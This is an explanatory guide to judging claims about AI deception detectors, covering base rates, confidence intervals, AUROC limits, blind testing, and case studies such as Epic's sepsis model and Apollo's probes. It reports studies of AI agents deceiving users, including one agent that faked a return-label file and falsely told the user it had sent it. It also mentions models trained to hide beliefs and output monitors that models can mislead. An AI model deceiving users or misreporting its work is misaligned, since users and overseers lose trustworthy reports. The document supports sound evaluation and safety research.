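Confidentiality terms that let companies hide bad results are a more serious problem. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of several AI developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without any public notice. It could also have such information removed, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, but considers it better than earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some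 reports for approval. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, the published results will look better than the full set would.

Announcing each review before it starts would fix much of this, for the same reason that a team should number its hash commitments in public. Some companies would refuse to take part on those terms, which may be why METR didn't insist on them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes the purpose of outside assessments as confirming claims about safety, but the reviews are little better than advertising if a company publishes only the ones that confirm its claims.

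### Two reviewers and a week with the 400 answers

Suppose the invented team invites two reviewers for the week of 1 March 2027, two weeks after its announcement. One has built lie detectors, and the other publicly criticised the announcement. The team lets them run the detector and gives them all 400 answers and prompts, with users' personal details blacked out. The reviewers will learn which chatbot gave 40 of the deceptive answers, so they must keep its name secret until 3 May.

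At five minutes an answer, each reviewer would need about 33 hours to label the whole set, which is most of a working week. Instead, they both label the 100 deceptive answers and a random 100 of the 300 honest ones, which takes each of them about 17 hours. The team first shuffles the answers and removes its own labels and the detector's flags, so that neither can influence the reviewers. The reviewers spend the rest of the week on the other questions below.

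| Question | What the reviewers could establish |
|---|---|
| Are these the files the team sealed in January? | Yes, by recomputing the fingerprints |
| Does the detector flag 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and 6 of the 300 honest ones? | Yes, by rerunning it |
| Are the labels sound? | Mostly, for the 200 answers they label, though some will stay in dispute |
| Had the detector met any test answers in training? | Only as far as the team shows them all its training examples |
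| Did the team drop awkward answers before sealing the set? | Not from the test set alone |
| Did the team fix the threshold before it saw any results? | No, although they can ask each team member separately |
| Does the detector work in ordinary conversations? | No |

The reviewers could look for dropped answers by adapting METR's method. The team's accounts with the chatbot companies should list every prompt it sent. The reviewers would pick 100 prompts at random from that list and check that each one is in the test set or that the team has a written reason for leaving it out.

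If the team refuses to show them this history, and they disagree with three of its labels, their statement might read:

> We reviewed version 1.0 of the detector from 1 to 5 March 2027. We saw all 400 test answers and their prompts, apart from users' personal details, and the files matched the fingerprints published in January. We reran the detector and got the announced counts. We labelled 200 of the answers ourselves and disagreed with the team about three, which it calls deceptive and we consider honest mistakes. The detector flagged all three. Counting them as honest leaves the detection rate at 95% but raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%. The team refused to show us the full history of its prompts, so we cannot say whether it left out answers that the detector got wrong. We did not test the detector on new answers. The team paid each of us $4,000 in advance. It could remove only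 personal details, unpublished prompts and the name of one chatbot from this statement, and it removed nothing.

The team can now add to its announcement that two outsiders reran the test and got the same counts, with a link to the full statement, but it can't say that they confirmed the detector works. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes, so if the team releases version 1.1 in April, it can't use the March review to advertise that version.

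## Reading a detector's accuracy figures

Many early claims come without data, a proof or a reviewers' statement, so readers have only the figures in the announcement. The invented team reports that its detector flagged 95 of 100 deceptive answers and 6 of 300 honest ones. A reader can use these figures to estimate how often the detector's flags would be right in real use and how much of the result could be luck. The reader can't tell from them whether the test was fair, and so also has to ask the team about it.

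### How often a flag is right

Three formulas cover most of what a reader needs:

- Detection rate = deceptive answers flagged ÷ all deceptive answers = 95 ÷ 100 = 95%
- False alarm rate = honest answers flagged ÷ all honest answers = 6 ÷ 300 = 2%
- Precision = deceptive answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged = 95 ÷ 101 = 94%

The 94% applies only to the test, where the team used three honest answers for every deceptive one, a base rate of 25%. Lies are probably much rarer in ordinary use. For any base rate:

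precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies this formula to 100,000 answers.

| Base rate | Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the test) | 23,750 of 25,000 | 1,500 of 75,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 1,800 of 90,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 of 1,000 | 1,980 of 99,000 | 32% |
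| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 4.5% |

When 1% of answers are lies, about two in three flagged answers are honest. The detector is unchanged, but there are now 99 honest answers it could wrongly flag for every lie.

Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of deception, which is 47.5 here. At a 1% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 47.5 to 99, a 32% chance. Halving the false alarm rate would double the factor, while catching every lie would raise it only to 50. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models as checkers of academic citations, shows the same effect. If 2% of citations were fake, about 24 of every 25 GPT-5.1 flags would be wrong, a precision of 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fakes but would reach 9.3% because it raised far fewer false alarms.

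Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when failures are rare. At a 1% base rate, the invented detector would classify 97,970 of the 100,000 answers correctly, an accuracy of about 98%, while a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Whether a precision of 32% is good enough depends on what a company does with the flagged answers. Staff who read them would find about one lie in every three, compared with one in 100 if they picked answers at random. But if the company blocked every flagged answer, it would block about twice as many honest answers as deceptive ones.

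The true base rate is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. For AI systems that range is wide. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. They put the models under pressure, for example with a notice that seemed to come from someone in authority. An AI judge found deception in 25% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs it could classify and in none of those for Claude Opus 5. Deception is presumably rarer without the pressure.

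### How much could be luck

Another 400 answers of the same kind would give slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The intervals in the team's announcement, about 89% to 98% for the detection rate and (more exactly) 0.9% to 4.3% for the false alarm rate, are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate p in n answers, with z = 1.96, the formula is:

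[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is reliable only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can do worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated small tests and found that basic bootstrap intervals contained the true rate about 83% of the time, compared with about 95% for Wilson intervals.

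Uncertainty in the false alarm rate affects precision far more than uncertainty in the detection rate. At a 1% base rate, precision ranges only from 31% to 33% across the detection rate's interval, but from 18% to 51% across the false alarm rate's interval. If both rates vary across their intervals, precision could be anywhere from 17% to 52%, or from 2% to 10% at a 0.1% base rate. The team would therefore learn most by testing more honest answers. If it flagged 60 of 3,000, the false alarm rate would still be 2%, but the range for precision at a 1% base rate would narrow to about 27% to 38%.

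Suppose the detector had flagged none of the 300 honest answers. The usual formula would then give a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that false alarms never happen. But, as in the test of Google's quantum circuits, an error rate of 1% would produce no errors in 300 tries about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

When a test finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of answers tested gives roughly the highest plausible rate. The detector raised no false alarms on 300 honest answers, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At that rate, if 1% of answers were lies, it would raise 990 false alarms while catching 950 lies, and more than half its flags would be wrong. By the same rule, Claude Opus 5's zero in 472 runs is compatible with deception in up to about 0.6% of such runs.

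All these ranges assume that each answer is separate evidence. If the team wrote ten prompts and reworded each one ten times, the detector may catch or miss all ten versions of a prompt, and the 100 deceptive answers may provide little more evidence than ten would. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary intervals, including Wilson's, are too narrow for grouped questions like these. Readers therefore need to know how many different prompts and chatbots the answers came from.

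### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Some announcements give only an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. AUROC is a reasonable measure for researchers who want to know whether a model's activations contain any sign of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for that purpose and leaves performance under strict false alarm limits to future work. But someone using the detector has to choose one threshold, and AUROC combines results from all thresholds, including those that would cause far too many false alarms.

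If a detector scores 6% of honest answers above every lie and the other 94% below every lie, it has a high AUROC of 0.94. But it catches no lies at a false alarm rate of 2%, because any threshold low enough to catch one also flags that 6% of honest answers.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that a jailbreak detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one type of attack on Llama 2. It caught 11% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. Across four detectors, four language models and 12 types of attack, the best average AUROC was 0.962. But with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

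Zhang and colleagues tested a deception probe that had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 1% false alarms, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few deceptive runs, the true detection rate at 2% false alarms could plausibly be from 41% to 71%. A reader who sees only an AUROC should ask for the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, and for the counts behind both.

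### Faults that the figures cannot reveal

Confidence intervals allow for luck in sampling, but not for mistakes in how a team built or ran its test.

A detector trained on answers from its test set, or on very similar ones, may be picking up quirks of the collection rather than signs of lying. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a classifier of malicious prompts with an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from the collections it was trained on. On collections left out of its training, the AUROC was 0.912, so its chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. A team's assurance that no answer appears in both the training and test sets is therefore not enough, because both sets may still come from the same collection.

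If a team picked its detector's threshold because it worked best on the test data, part of the detector's measured success was luck that won't recur. Medical researchers measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. When they chose the best cutoff in samples of 100 people, they overstated the questionnaire's detection rate by 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the error was 1.8 points. A cutoff fixed in advance gave accurate results on average.

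A team can make the same mistake with other settings. Tehabsim and colleagues reran one jailbreak detector with 50 random seeds, the numbers that control its random choices. The seeds used in the published version ranked first by average AUROC for three language models and second for the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but a user who picks another seed should expect a lower score.

**Easy or staged failures.** Smith and colleagues looked at a popular honesty test in which one prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight") before assuring the president that the documents were safe. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that flags such answers may only be recognising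 fiction.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is closer to what users fear. An agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and, without being instructed to lie, told the user it had sent the printable label.

An average can hide such differences. At one threshold, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues ran on Llama 2 caught 94% of one type of attack but only 3% of attacks that used Zulu. In the invented test, 40 of the deceptive answers came from one chatbot. If the detector caught all 40, it caught 55 of the other 60, or 92%. The honest answers in a test can also be too easy to classify. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on a tidy set of instructions, but the same thresholds gave 12% to 27% false alarms on real users' prompts.

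**Unreliable labels.** A detection rate measures agreement with whoever labelled the answers. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models they tested, as the judge. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that an automated judge had called harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard. When false alarms are rare, changing a few labels can greatly affect precision. If the invented team accepted its two reviewers' changes to three labels, the detector's precision at a 1% base rate would fall from 32% to 24%.

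Zhang and colleagues calculated their deception rates only from runs on which the judge reached a firm verdict. For GPT-6 Astra, that was 405 of 477 runs, of which seven were deceptive (1.7%). If the other 72 had all been deceptive, the rate would have been 17%. That is very unlikely, but the 405 runs were not a random sample, and doubtful cases are rarely typical. Readers can calculate this upper limit only because Zhang and colleagues published the number of runs they left out.

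Suppose the invented team had dropped 30 suspected lies because its labellers disagreed about them. If all 30 were lies and the detector flagged half of them, its real detection rate would be 110 of 130, or 85%. Some teams check only the answers their detector flagged. They can report its precision but not its detection rate, because they haven't looked for the lies it missed.

| Fault | Question for the team | Answer that should worry the reader |
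|---|---|---|
| Training examples in the test set | Did the test and training answers come from the same prompts, chatbots or collections? | "We split one collection at random." |
| Threshold chosen on the test data | When did you fix the threshold, and how many versions of the detector did you try? | "We used the threshold that worked best." |
| Easy or staged failures | What made the chatbots lie, and what is the detection rate for each kind of lie? | "We told them to lie", or only an overall average |
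| Unreliable labels | Who labelled the answers, could they see the flags, and how often did they disagree? | "An AI model labelled them all", with no human check |
| Subset not drawn at random | How many answers did you start with, and why did you leave some out? | "We kept the clear cases." |

A refusal to answer should worry the reader too, since a team can answer all five questions without revealing a single test prompt.

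### Comparing figures from different tests

If a rival announced a detector with a 97% detection rate, many readers would conclude that it was better than the invented team's detector. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why such conclusions often fail. The paper examines attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to misbehave. Two such rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same quantity.

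One published comparison broke the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for an older method. The new method got 392 responses to each harmful request and counted as successful if any one of them worked, while the older method got a single response. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller version of Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

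The second condition fails when the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, makes different mistakes on different models. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

(judge's detection rate × α) + (judge's false alarm rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each misbehave in 50% of cases and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates of misbehavior are 60% and 46%. The judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30% on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. The test requests can also be flawed. Of ten "harmful" requests about political activities in one published set, the researchers found only one that would clearly break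 OpenAI's rules if a model complied.

Zhang and colleagues measured their deception probe's detection rate per task but set its false alarm rate at 1% per turn, and the agents took an average of 16 turns per task. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest 16-turn tasks would have at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that figure, but a reader still can't compare the probe's 1% per turn with another detector's 1% per conversation.

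The rival's 97% may therefore come from easier lies, a looser threshold or more generous labels. It may also be luck, since a score of 97 out of 100 has a confidence interval of about 92% to 99%, which overlaps most of the invented team's interval. To find out, someone would have to run both detectors on the same answers, with the same labels and thresholds that give the same false alarm rate.

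## Testing a detector without seeing its data or design

Neither team would have to reveal its data or design for a comparison like this. In a black-box test, the tester supplies inputs and sees only the tool's outputs. Such a test can also show whether the detector works on new answers, which the invented team's two reviewers did not settle in March.

### How to run a blind test

Suppose a university group tests version 1.0 of the detector in May 2027. The test is blind if the team doesn't know which answers count as deceptive and the people who label the answers don't know which ones the detector flags. The group takes these steps:

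1. It publishes the claim it is testing, the number of answers it will use and the result that will count as a pass.
2. It writes its own prompts and collects answers from chatbot versions that came out after the team sealed its detector in January, so the detector can't have met these answers in training.
3. Two people label every answer and record the ones they disagree about.
4. They hand the labels to a third party, such as another university, which publishes the file's fingerprint.
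5. The group runs the detector once on the answers, in random order and without labels. It also runs a simple baseline on them.
6. The third party compares both sets of flags with the labels and publishes the counts, whether or not the detector passes.

The third party keeps the labels from the team, and its fingerprint stops the group from secretly relabelling awkward answers after seeing the flags.

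The baseline shows whether the detector does better than a simpler method. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examines methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model, and reports that simple rules based on response length can rival complex methods. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every new method with naive classifiers and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

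For the invented detector, the baseline could be an ordinary chatbot. The group would ask it whether each answer is deceptive, after using a separate set of answers to set its threshold so that it flags about 2% of honest ones. If the chatbot then catches 93% of the lies, few people will need the new detector.

The honest and deceptive answers should come from the same kinds of prompt. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising the prompt.

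### How many answers the test needs

For planning, the group can take the familiar formula for a confidence interval and solve it for the number of answers:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the rate the group expects, E is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a detection rate of 95% to within 3 percentage points, the group needs 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03², or about 203 deceptive answers. To estimate a false alarm rate of 2% to within 1 point, it needs about 753 honest answers.

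The group should still report the result with a Wilson interval. If the detector flagged 193 of the 203 deceptive answers, the interval would run from about 91% to 97%. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many answers. Equally precise rates for separate kinds of deception, such as flattery and false claims of finished work, would require about 203 deceptive answers of each kind.

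Labelling the 956 answers would take each labeller about 80 hours at five minutes an answer. The group will have to label more answers if fewer than about a fifth of them turn out to be deceptive.

The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the group requires the detector to catch at least 188 of the 203 lies and raise no more than 21 false alarms. A detector exactly as good as the team says would miss each mark about 5% of the time, so it would fail the test about one time in ten. A detector that catches only 90% of lies would still reach 188 about 13% of the time. If the group considers that too lenient, it should add more answers to the test rather than move the mark after seeing the result.

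### What the owner has to provide

The team has to supply the version it announced, set to the threshold it announced, and say what input the detector needs. It should state in advance which languages, chatbots and answer lengths the detector is meant for. The group can test the detector outside those limits but should report those results separately. The group needs written permission to publish.

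If the detector is a probe, the group can record the activations itself when the model's weights are public, but it needs the developer's help with a closed model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested three detectors of AI-written text. It recorded each detector's version because the makers can change their tools without notice. It could send passages to two of the detectors automatically, but its subscription to the third didn't include that option, so it used the bulk upload page on its maker's website.

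### What each side can learn from the queries

The team may worry that the test will expose the detector's design. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders with ordinary query access can work out a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a copy. Someone who sent a detector thousands of slightly different versions of one answer could learn which changes remove the flag, then train a chatbot to make them.

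The team can reasonably limit the group to an agreed number of queries and forbid it to build a detector from the results. It could also return only flags, since numerical scores reveal more about the detector. But without scores, the group can't calculate an AUROC or test how the detector would perform at another threshold.

The group has the opposite worry, because if the detector runs on the team's servers, the team receives all 956 answers and could train version 1.1 on them. Its staff could even read the answers and send back their own verdicts instead of the detector's. It is safest for the team to hand over the program on a laptop with no internet connection. If the team won't, the group should demand all the flags within about an hour, too little time for people to read the answers. Either way, the group should collect new answers to test the next version and can publish the old ones.

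### Questions that need inside access

An auditor can learn some facts about a system from its outputs. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing tools. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

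The results were very different when the auditor had to catch a cheating developer. In Goyal and colleagues' scenario, the developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no output did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

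The classifiers in that experiment were much simpler than a deception detector, but the university group would have the same problem with a hosted tool, because the flags alone don't show that the sealed detector produced them. To confirm that it did, the group would need a zero-knowledge proof or a reviewer with inside access. The group would also need the team's training data to find out whether the team had trained the detector on the original 400 answers before January.

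Monitors that read only a model's output have a further weakness, because models can produce answers that mislead them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of outside tests from a tool many had already bought. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a proprietary model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

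Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis prediction model without knowing how the company had trained it, because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis occurring in 7% of the stays.

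Fierce Healthcare reported that the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and other data the company had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases with a false alarm rate of 17%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected those suspicions.

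One hospital's result couldn't establish how well the model would work elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the model reached Epic's figures in some places. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later comparison, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

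Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. In an online meeting in 2025, the company told researchers that the new version's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. This time the evidence supported the claim. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

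The new model still raised many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold for this detection rate was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, so the reported accuracy doesn't apply to them.

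In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo released its code, which allowed Cooney and colleagues to find the threshold error. New kinds of lies also caused problems for the probe.

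Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies from several language models. Some models lied because of a prompt and others because of their training. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's type of probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings. Detectors had particular trouble when the transcript alone didn't show that the model was lying.

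Goyal and colleagues trained new probes on one part of Liars' Bench, in which models lie about simple facts when told to. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on lies of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds. Training them on more of these lies usually made them slightly worse at detecting other kinds. The probes' lowest AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.49, on questions about hazardous knowledge where the model was under pressure to answer wrongly.

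That is the part of Liars' Bench whose labels Cooney and colleagues doubted. Even if all the labels they disputed were wrong, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.77. Bad labels may therefore have lowered the score, but they can't explain a result no better than chance.

The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie held a hidden belief and denied it. One model used feminine word endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, then said it had no information about the user's gender. On models like these, the balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell almost to chance, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold no longer did. A blind test at the announced threshold would reveal this failure.

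von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at why such probes fail. They had language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 responses that a person had checked. The honest answers came from the same models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

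But the instruction to play a character appeared only before the false answers, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put the same instruction before the honest answers too. The score of one of Apollo's probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the score of another, which Apollo had trained on role-play, fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The score of Cooney and colleagues' probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The score of a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts barely changed.

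In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on problems like this, which suggests those probes were partly detecting disobedience.

The doubt that Smith and colleagues raised about role-play also applies to the flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count the character's answers as lies because they contradict what the model says in its usual role. Someone who rejects that definition could excuse some of the failures with the characters, but not those on the arithmetic problems. The researchers also built a probe that scored 0.98 with the characters and 1.00 on the arithmetic. They designed its training data to overcome the faults they were testing for, so someone else now needs to test it.

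### Detectors of AI-written text and hallucinations

Pangram sells a detector of AI-written text. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), published on the company's website, claims that the detector had the lowest false alarm rate in the industry, and that claim has held up in outside testing.

Later that year, Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists at the University of Chicago, tested Pangram and three other detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, and had four language models each write a matching passage for every one. Pangram's false alarm rate was the lowest or joint lowest in all six genres and never exceeded 1%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

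Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then scored, which makes every detector look more accurate than it would be on new passages. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, and few customers would adjust it that much. However, Pangram also made almost no errors on longer passages when Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds in other ways.

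Epoch AI avoided the problem by using each tool's result at its default setting. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors and had three newer language models write the AI passages, half from a basic prompt and half in imitation of a particular author. The table shows the errors made by the tool versions available in June 2026.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
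| AI passages missed, basic prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Pangram's claim of few false alarms held up again. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of the 495 human-written passages, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages. Pangram's detection rate depended on the kind of text, as in the Workado case. It missed 10% of the imitations overall, but almost half (16 of 33) of the scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

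A test that used only human writing would have missed this weakness. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* makes the same point about a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts in that test, but this doesn't show how much AI writing they would catch.

Hallucination detectors have done worse. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a test of 22 methods on 12 language models and six collections of text. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote using supplied documents, every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. The test also included a baseline that used only the text's wording. Where this baseline does well, a method that reads the model's internal activations may be detecting phrasing rather than the model's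 uncertainty.

### Using a detector before anyone has tested it

If a company wants to use the invented detector before the university group publishes its report, it can run the detector silently. The detector checks every chatbot answer and records its flags, but the staff who review the answers don't see the flags and continue their existing checks.

The flags have to stay hidden because they can influence the labels. Wong and colleagues faced this problem in their 2026 study because doctors were already receiving alerts from the new model. An alert could prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which the researchers then used to identify sepsis, so the model might look more accurate than it was. The researchers thought it would be ideal to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a flag may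 look harder at that answer and decide a doubtful case against the chatbot.

After the usual checks, someone else can mix flagged and unflagged answers and label them without knowing which were flagged. If the team's rates hold and 1% of answers are deceptive, the detector will flag about 2,930 of every 100,000. Labelling a random 300 of those would estimate the detector's precision to within about 5 percentage points. The detection rate is much harder to measure this way. The company would have to label about 20,300 randomly chosen answers to find 203 lies in ordinary use, so it still needs the blind test.

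Meanwhile, the company should keep all its existing safeguards, including human reviews, limits on what the chatbot may do and a way for users to complain. It shouldn't block answers or discipline anyone because of a flag, or treat unflagged answers as checked. At the announced detection rate, the detector would miss 50 of the 1,000 lies in 100,000 answers. If it caught only half of this chatbot's lies, it would miss 500, and the company would be unlikely to notice if it had stopped reading unflagged answers.

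Before the silent run starts, the company should write down the conditions for ending it, such as the detector passing the blind test and reaching a precision high enough for the planned use. If the team later releases version 1.1, or the chatbot's developer updates the model, the company should run the detector silently again.
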